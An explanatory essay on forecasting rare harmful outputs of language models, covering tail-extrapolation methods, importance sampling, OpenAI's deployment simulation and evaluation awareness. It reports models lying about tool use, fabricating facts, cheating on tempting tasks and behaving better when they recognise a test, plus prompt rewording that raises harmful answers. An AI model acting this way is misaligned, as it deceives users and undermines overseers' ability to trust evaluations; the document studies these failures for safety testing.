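A benchmark records whether the model's answer to each prompt was harmful. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer may have had a 1% chance of a harmful one, or a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for every prompt in a small test and use the highest values to forecast the highest value among many more prompts. They can therefore estimate how likely harmful outputs are even when the test produced none.

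### A line through the ten highest scores

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so every forecast score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Let S(x) be the share of prompts that score above x. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, plot them against log S, and fit a straight line by least squares:

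log S(x) = ax + b

The slope a is negative. Setting S to 1/n gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that one prompt in n exceeds. This is the forecast for the highest score among n prompts.

Suppose that the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 prompts is 1 in 10,000, and that the tenth highest, which about 1 prompt in 100 reaches, is 1 in 1,000,000. A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here, −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5.

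| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% (forecast) |

If the line holds for all prompts, the average harm rate is about 1.3 in a million. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would have had a 99.9% chance of finding no harmful answers, and the rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 0.3% for the harm rate. The line gives a much more specific estimate, but over 90% of that average comes from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, where the test has at most one data point.

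The forecast is also sensitive to the highest scores. If the top prompt in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.03%. If it were 1 in 1,000, the forecast would be 18%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

### Why the line might be straight

Extreme-value theory studies the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem says that if the largest of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance that the largest draw exceeds x is

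1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ and β set its location and spread. For large x, this is very close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in x. The largest of n scores exceeds a high x with probability close to n × S(x), so log S(x) must be nearly straight too.

The theorem doesn't determine which family applies to elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing effort grows. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar line. This analogy is a reason to try the method, but trusting it requires experimental evidence.

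### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. For each topic, another model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out a dangerous fact. The researchers calculated the probability that the tested model would answer each prompt with a specific sentence containing that fact. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual highest.

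The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Jones and colleagues compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the highest. The table gives their average errors as factors.

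| Quantity forecast | Typical error of the line | Typical error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of prompts above a high threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |

The line underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But even someone who knew exactly what level one prompt in n exceeds would underestimate the highest probability among n prompts 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of them exceeds the level. The line therefore tends to be too high, which is the safer error for this purpose.

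A particular sentence is only one of many ways a model can reveal a fact. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted the answers that contained a key word. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but probabilities measured from 100 answers can't fall between zero and 1%, which leaves less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

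Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could help a red team decide which of two models should write its attacks. For the same budget, the team could get many prompts from a cheap model or 10 to 100 times fewer from an expensive one. Over 223 settings, choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. That gain is useful to a tester who can tolerate some wrong choices, but it is hardly enough to base a release on.

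### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users take models into new settings. They also tested forecasts only for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million.

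*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the line's forecast can be wrong even when the distribution stays the same. With only ten scores, some error is unavoidable, and the standard way of placing them on the plot makes the forecast too high on average. The true tail may also curve. For example, if the scores follow a normal distribution, their largest values approach the Gumbel family so slowly that log S is still visibly curved at the sizes people test.

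The most dangerous error occurs when the test omits a rare kind of prompt. The line then describes only the common prompts, but the worst prompt in deployment comes from the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a close overall match between test and deployment prompts does not prevent this error. If a deployment of N prompts contains about two of a new and very risky kind, standard measures of the difference between the two distributions are close to zero for large N, but the worst prompt can be worse by any amount.

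They tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. When they forecast a toxicity rating of WildChat conversations instead, the line was too high on average, apparently because it ran past the highest possible rating. Developers therefore cannot rely on the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found as a safety margin elsewhere.

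Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it on many sets of prompts until the line fitted to a small sample predicts the worst result in a larger one. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. But the training sets included the rare prompts that the small samples usually missed, so the method helps only with dangers that the developer can already sample. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

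*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives any answer a judge would call harmful, not just a single target sentence. The method adjusts the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from this altered version, and corrects for the change by importance sampling. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but the tester must have access to the model's weights.

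Their results also show that a test with one answer per prompt can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording one request for ways to spread xenophobia raised its elicitation probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

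Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test is much easier than the ones above because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both groups.

### Estimating one output in a billion

An earlier approach estimates how often a model produces a rare output when the distribution of inputs is known exactly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) generated random text from simple rules and estimated how often a small model would predict a particular next word. They chose words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running the model on about 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the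 model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would probably not produce even one case.

The importance sampling methods search for inputs that push the model towards the chosen word. The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. One version splits the model's final internal state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs, and assumes they are also independent. It can then combine each input's first part with every input's second part, so 65,536 inputs provide about 4 billion artificial combinations.

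Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when its search finds no example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest words, so the estimate is zero. It also finds that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because the method treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent when they may not be.

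*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of excessively long and endlessly repetitive answers in steps, and checks its estimates against direct sampling. The method finds a threshold that about a tenth of inputs exceed, then a higher one that a tenth of those exceed, and so on. Six steps reach a probability of one in a million, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/rate rather than with 1/rate. This works if inputs that come close to failure help the search find inputs that fail. A long answer is a natural step towards a longer one, but a polite refusal may not indicate that an unusual phrase would unlock a harmful answer.

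### Choosing which prompts to run again

A tester who can only sample answers has to decide how many to draw from each prompt. Kher and colleagues always run the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the variance of the number of prompts with refusal rates above a chosen threshold. If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt's refusal rate is below the threshold, that prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance. A prompt with γ at 50% adds 0.25, and one with γ at 1% adds about 0.01. The method is efficient for counting unreliable prompts, but it gives no priority to a prompt that looks safe and has a small chance of a very harmful answer.

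Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, look for failures among prompts that have not yet produced any. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each on two models, then collected 150 answers per prompt in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
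| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 | 214 |
| Share of those failures found in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Collecting thirty times as many answers hardly changed the estimated failure rate but revealed hundreds more prompts that could cause a failure. To find such prompts sooner, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-answer results to rank the apparently safe prompts by their wording and meaning. Testing the top tenth found about two and a half times as many hidden failures for Qwen as testing a random tenth would have. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to those that had already caused failures worked nearly as well.

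The ranking still leaves most hidden failures outside the top tenth, and Broadwater and Broadwater say that a low rank does not show a prompt is safe. The judge could also inflate the failure count, because one flagged answer in 150 is enough to count a prompt as a failure. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, it would raise about 84 false alarms over the 841,500 answers to Gemma's apparently safe prompts, which could account for a large part of the 214 failures. The human check covered only 200 answers, too few to rule out a false alarm rate that low.

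### Stopping at the first failure

Adaptive testers often stop when they find what they are looking for. Suppose one tester decides in advance to sample 1,000 answers and finds one failure, on the last answer. Another decides to sample until the first failure, which also comes on answer 1,000. If the failure rate is p, the probabilities of their results are:

fixed number of answers: 1,000 × p × (1 − p)^999

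stopping at the first failure: p × (1 − p)^999

The factor of 1,000 is the number of places where the first tester's single failure could have fallen. It is the same for every p, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and both testers reach the same posterior. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.2%, and 95% of the probability lies below 0.47%.

The same cancellation happens under any stopping rule that depends only on the results so far, because the probability of continuing or stopping, given those results, doesn't depend on p. Kher and colleagues can therefore choose each prompt based on earlier answers and still use the ordinary Beta posterior. The cancellation would fail if the tester stopped because of other information about the failure rate, such as a colleague's unpublished result, and left that information out of the calculation.

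A confidence limit also depends on results that didn't occur. The first tester's upper 95% limit is 0.47%, the failure rate at which 1,000 answers would have a 5% chance of including at most one failure. The second tester's is 0.30%, the rate at which the first 999 answers would have a 5% chance of all being harmless. Both testers got the same answers, but their limits differ because they would have acted differently if the answers had been different.

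Stopping at the first failure also biases the observed failure frequency. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and many testers each stop at their first failure, their observed frequencies will average about 0.69%, nearly seven times the true rate, because those who happen to see a failure early record very high frequencies. A report should therefore state the stopping rule even if its own analysis is Bayesian, so that readers can calculate a confidence limit or judge the raw frequency.

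### What replaces the cost of waiting

Passive testing takes roughly 1/p trials to observe a failure with probability p. In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues avoid sampling each prompt repeatedly by calculating the probability of a specific sentence, which takes one pass through the model however small the probability is. This gives only a lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer, because other sentences could be just as harmful. Estimating the full probability requires sampling answers, which again takes many trials when failures are rare. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability was one in a million, so measuring it by ordinary sampling would take millions of answers to that prompt alone. Importance sampling reduces the number, but it depends on an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original.

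Finding the prompts that cause failures takes separate effort. Suppose that 1 real prompt in 100,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. Such prompts would add 5 in a million to the average harm rate, almost four times the rate that the fitted line implies. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of them. An observer who thought before the test that there was a 10% chance that such prompts existed should still think the chance is 9.9% after seeing none, however well the line fits the other prompts.

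A tester needs about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one of this kind. The number of prompts needed therefore still scales with one over the rate for kinds of prompt that behave unlike the rest, and assuming a straight tail amounts to assuming that no such kinds exist. That assumption is more reasonable when risk varies gradually with wording than when a model has a hidden trigger. A high forecast is more useful than a low one because the developer can inspect the prompts at the top of the list and fix the problems they reveal. Relying on a low forecast requires separate evidence about which prompts people will send.

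## Replaying real conversations to predict a model's failure rates

The developer of a popular chatbot has good evidence about which prompts people will send to a new model, because it has records of what they sent to the previous one. OpenAI uses those records to estimate a new model's failure rates before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its predictions with what happened after release. The method is a form of representative sampling, and the previous model's failure rates provide a prior.

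### How the simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. For each kind on the list, fix the instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. The share of replies it flags is the predicted failure rate.
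5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

One trial is therefore one reply. The same grader produces both rates, so comparing them doesn't test the grader's accuracy. If the grader missed half of all lies both before and after release, the predicted rate could still match the observed rate exactly.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The rates apply to that part of ChatGPT's use.

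### The GPT-5.4 study

The main study predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation predicts the rates better than assuming that they stay where they were for the previous model, GPT-5.2.
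- It predicts them better than estimates based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had failed.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April it replaced them with predictions from a more realistic version of the simulation, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. So the outcomes could not have influenced the predictions, but the team made the final ones after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

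OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives some estimates made at the time. It estimated that 46.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. The observed rate was 63.4, so this earlier estimate was closer than the April prediction of 36.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its predictions for GPT-5-series models.

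The limit of 0.003% in the third hypothesis comes from a calculation similar to the rule of three. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. At a rate of 0.00286%, they would expect 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The rule of three would give a limit nearly seven times lower, but it applies to only one kind of failure and assumes that the audit would detect even a single case.

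The audit found no new behaviours in GPT-5.4. The evidence that it would have detected one is weak, because it rests on a single example, calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic and presented this as a search. When Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it detected the behaviour, which means it would have done so before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and one success in one attempt is little evidence of how often the audit would detect rarer behaviours.

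### The previous model's rate as a prior

The simplest forecast is that nothing will change, and the simulation did not beat it overall. To compare the two forecasts, Williams and colleagues scored each predicted rate p against the K failures observed in N real replies:

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

This loss is the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. The difference between two forecasts' losses is therefore the log of their likelihood ratio, and the forecast that made the observed count more probable has the lower loss. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the old rates (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the first hypothesis.

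The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A pattern like this is expected, because when a rate has hardly changed, the old rate is nearly right and a simulation mostly adds its own errors. Developers can't use this pattern directly to decide when to trust the simulation, since they don't know beforehand which rates will change.

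The table shows five of the categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The average loss depends mainly on a few categories, because common failures contribute much more to it than rare ones. Compared with the old rates, the simulation did best on lying about tools and worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting that one number changed the average from favouring the simulation (p = 0.20) to favouring the old rates.

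A Bayesian doesn't have to choose between the two forecasts. Suppose the logarithm of the new rate has a normal prior centred on the logarithm of the old rate, with standard deviation σ₀, and the simulation measures it with an independent error of standard deviation σ₁. The posterior mean is then a weighted average:

(log old rate/σ₀² + log simulated rate/σ₁²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²)

Across the 20 categories, the root-mean-square error on a log scale was a factor of about 2.1 for the old rates and 2.4 for the simulation. The two should therefore get roughly equal weight, which makes the combined estimate close to their geometric mean. Scored on the published rates, the geometric mean has a lower total loss than either forecast alone. But the improvement is small and depends on the same few categories, and the weights were chosen after the outcomes were known. Averaging also can't help when both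 forecasts err in the same direction, and both were too low in 11 of the 20 categories.

### The worst miss

The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The old rate of 11.0 was much closer to the observed rate. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

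To find the source of such errors, they ran a second simulation after the release, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This splits the error into two factors:

predicted rate/observed rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations/rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations/observed rate)

Both rates in the first fraction come from simulation, so that fraction measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares GPT-5.4's rate in simulation with its rate in real use on the same kind of conversation, so it measures how much the simulated environment differs from the real one.

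The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category's prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the miss on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed. Only predictions for later models will show whether the fix works.

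The miss also shows why the number of simulated replies is a poor guide to the uncertainty. Suppose the prediction of 1.7 per 100,000 had come from 12 cases in 700,000 simulated replies. Treating those replies as real trials would give a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 3.0 per 100,000, and simulating more replies would only narrow that interval around the wrong value. The posterior has to include the simulation's own error, estimated by comparing earlier predictions with the rates later observed.

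Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because what happens next depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model generate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and had a third model judge which of two sessions, one real and one simulated, was real. At first, it chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

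### Real conversations against hard prompts

The simulation had a clearer advantage over Challenging Prompts, at least in predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. When a failure's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

These percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled over three releases, and only four of the 13 concern GPT-5.4. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were about extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any hard prompt on that topic, so the comparison could only predict no change. Excluding extremism, replay predicted 9 of 10 changes correctly and the hard prompts predicted 7. Over all 27 comparable changes, large and small, replay was correct on 20 and the hard prompts on 16.

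The simulation also predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the hard prompts did in 6 of the 9 categories that both covered (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirming their second hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Failure rates in use are hard to predict from the hard prompts, because OpenAI built the set from cases that its earlier models handled badly. OpenAI states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 19% of the hard prompts about harassment, about 340 times its rate in use. If that multiple were the same for every model, we could divide by it to estimate the rate in use, but it was about 750 for GPT-5 and 330 for GPT-5.4. A change in the score on hard prompts therefore doesn't translate into a similar change in use.

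Williams and colleagues tried to learn the conversion by fitting a line, for each category, to the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line with two parameters. For help with non-violent crime, unsafe answers to the hard prompts fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to none with GPT-5.4, and the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies in use. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4. Prompts on which older models failed reveal little about the failures that remain, as with the old debugging tests that Hamlet and Taylor distrusted.

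A failure rate measured on replayed conversations needs no conversion if those conversations resemble future use. Closer resemblance makes the prediction more accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using the WildChat replays, they could still identify the better of two models 64% of the time, so outside auditors without access to private conversations can learn something from public ones.

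Representative sampling is still poor at finding very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such failure, so finding none provides only 0.14 bits of evidence against it. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times daily. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about 1 failure in 200,000 messages.

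Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the rates of rarer failures. Importance sampling won't reveal failures that depend on a feature the old model lacked, because nobody used that feature in the old conversations. OpenAI therefore keeps its adversarial tests for rare and severe harms, where finding one failure matters more than estimating a rate.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

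Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it may produce a clean result without having a low failure rate in real use. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model complete transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use.

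The detector labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it usually recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

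The detector measures how well the model recognises tests when asked, but the model may notice fewer of them while doing a task. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched its written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. While doing a task, the model probably recognises tests more often than it says so, but less often than it can when asked.

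### How recognition weakens a clean result

Suppose that a safe model never fails, and that an unsafe one fails at rate u unless it recognises the test, in which case it always behaves well. If it recognises each transcript independently with probability g, its failure rate in the test is u(1 − g). The likelihood ratio of a clean result over n transcripts is then

(1 − u(1 − g))ⁿ ≈ L^(1 − g)

where L = (1 − u)ⁿ is the likelihood ratio without any recognition. The approximation is good when u is small. In bits, recognition multiplies the evidence by 1 − g.

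With 300 transcripts and a failure rate of 1%, the ratio L is 0.05, or 4.3 bits of evidence that the model is safe. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was unsafe would lower that to 0.6%. If the model recognises 99% of the transcripts, L becomes 0.05^0.01, or 0.97, which is 0.04 bits, and the same observer would lower the 10% only to 9.7%. The tester would then need 30,000 transcripts to get 4.3 bits. At the 5.1% recognition rate of the simulated conversations, L is 0.058, and the test loses only a twentieth of its evidence.

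The calculation assumes that the model recognises each transcript independently. But the transcripts in a test often share a format that lets the model recognise all of them at once. If the model has a 99% chance of recognising the whole test, it passes with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9905, and adding transcripts cannot bring the ratio below 0.99.

### How often recognition changes behaviour

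A model may recognise a test and behave no differently. Let k be the failure rate after recognition divided by the rate without it. The exponent in the formula then becomes 1 − g + gk, so recognition doesn't weaken the evidence from the tests if k is 1, but removes almost all of it if k is 0.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes an experiment that gives rough values of k for two Anthropic models. It used a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The table shows what those values would mean for the test with 300 transcripts if the model recognised 99% of them.

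| Effect of recognising the test | k | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Model always behaves well | 0 | 0.97 |
| As for Fable 5.2 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| As for Fable 5.1 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| No change | 1 | 0.05 |

These values are tentative, as peralice says of the whole study. They come from frequent cheating on one task and may not hold for rare failures. The models may also have recognised some of the tests without the added line, in which case the real k is lower. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a wider set of tempting tasks, compared with 30% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, so its low rate on the tempting tasks may overstate how honest it is elsewhere.

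Similarly, *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values influence their answers, reports that adding a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced bias in almost all the models tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model do worse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because it took the warning for an attack. The tests matched the real cases only approximately, but the result shows that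 k can exceed 1, in which case a developer would overestimate the failure rate in use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should report what models think a test is for, since different beliefs affect behaviour differently.

Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and co-authors, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only 5 of 25 models. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies when it seems to be observed and when it does not. Anthropic judged that signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 had only modest effects on its behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signs of awareness in that earlier model modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse.

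Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested are hard to interpret, however. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that a model's internal representations of being tested overlap with those that govern refusal. Changing the representations of being tested may therefore affect refusals directly, even if awareness doesn't influence behaviour.

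Testers also can't judge the effect by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. Opus 4.6 identified more tests than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested unprompted less often (in 2.3% of tests against 11.0%). Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers with a special symbol when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activations.

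*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six openly available models. All six had different internal representations for tests and real prompts, but this internal signal was almost unrelated to whether a model mentioned being tested.

Anthropic's reports on its newest models use internal signals to judge whether evaluation awareness influenced a model's choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by this standard, it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and a reader needs both to estimate k.

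Until developers publish such estimates, an analyst can treat k as another unknown with its own prior. If the analyst thinks recognition is equally likely to prevent every failure or to change nothing, the probability that an unsafe model passes is the average of 0.97 and 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 0.51, which is about one bit of evidence instead of 4.3. With simulated conversations, the ratio is between 0.05 and 0.058 in either case, so the analyst hardly needs to know k.

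## Choosing forecasting questions whose answers would change minds

An analyst who doesn't know how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour can run an experiment. Some beliefs about AI can't be tested this way. Nobody can run repeated trials of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so people who disagree about it have to look for earlier events that bear on the answer. Bayes' rule can show in advance which of those events are worth waiting for.

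### Two questions and a 10% prior

Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and can learn the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions. If the hypothesis is true, each question has a 50% chance of a yes. If it is false, the chance of a yes is 45% for the first question and 5% for the second.

| | First question (50% against 45%) | Second question (50% against 5%) |
|---|---|---|
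| Overall chance of a yes | 45.5% | 9.5% |
| Belief after a yes | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Belief after a no | 9.2% | 5.5% |
| Expected information | 0.00065 bits | 0.095 bits |
| Share of the maximum | 0.14% | 20% |

The expected posterior is 10% for both questions, as it must be, so the average doesn't help the forecaster choose. The second question is better because its answers would move the forecast further from 10%. To measure this, we can write the uncertainty in a probability p as

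H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and subtract the average uncertainty after the answer from the uncertainty before it. The result is the expected information. Like the evidence in a single test result, it is measured in bits, but it is an average over all the possible answers. Learning outright whether the hypothesis is true would remove all 0.469 bits of uncertainty in a 10% forecast, which is the maximum in the last row.

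The gap between the two probabilities is nine times as wide for the second question as for the first, but the second question provides about 146 times as much expected information. Expected information grows roughly with the square of that gap. A forecaster could therefore learn less from dozens of weakly relevant questions than from one good one.

### Good's theorem

In decision theory, the value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before making a choice. Suppose a regulator can take a precaution that costs $20 million, or do nothing and lose $100 million if the hypothesis is true. At 10%, doing nothing has the lower expected cost, $10 million. The first question is worthless to this regulator, because even a yes leaves the probability at 11%, well below the 20% at which the precaution pays for itself. A yes to the second question would justify the precaution.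 The expected cost of waiting for that answer is

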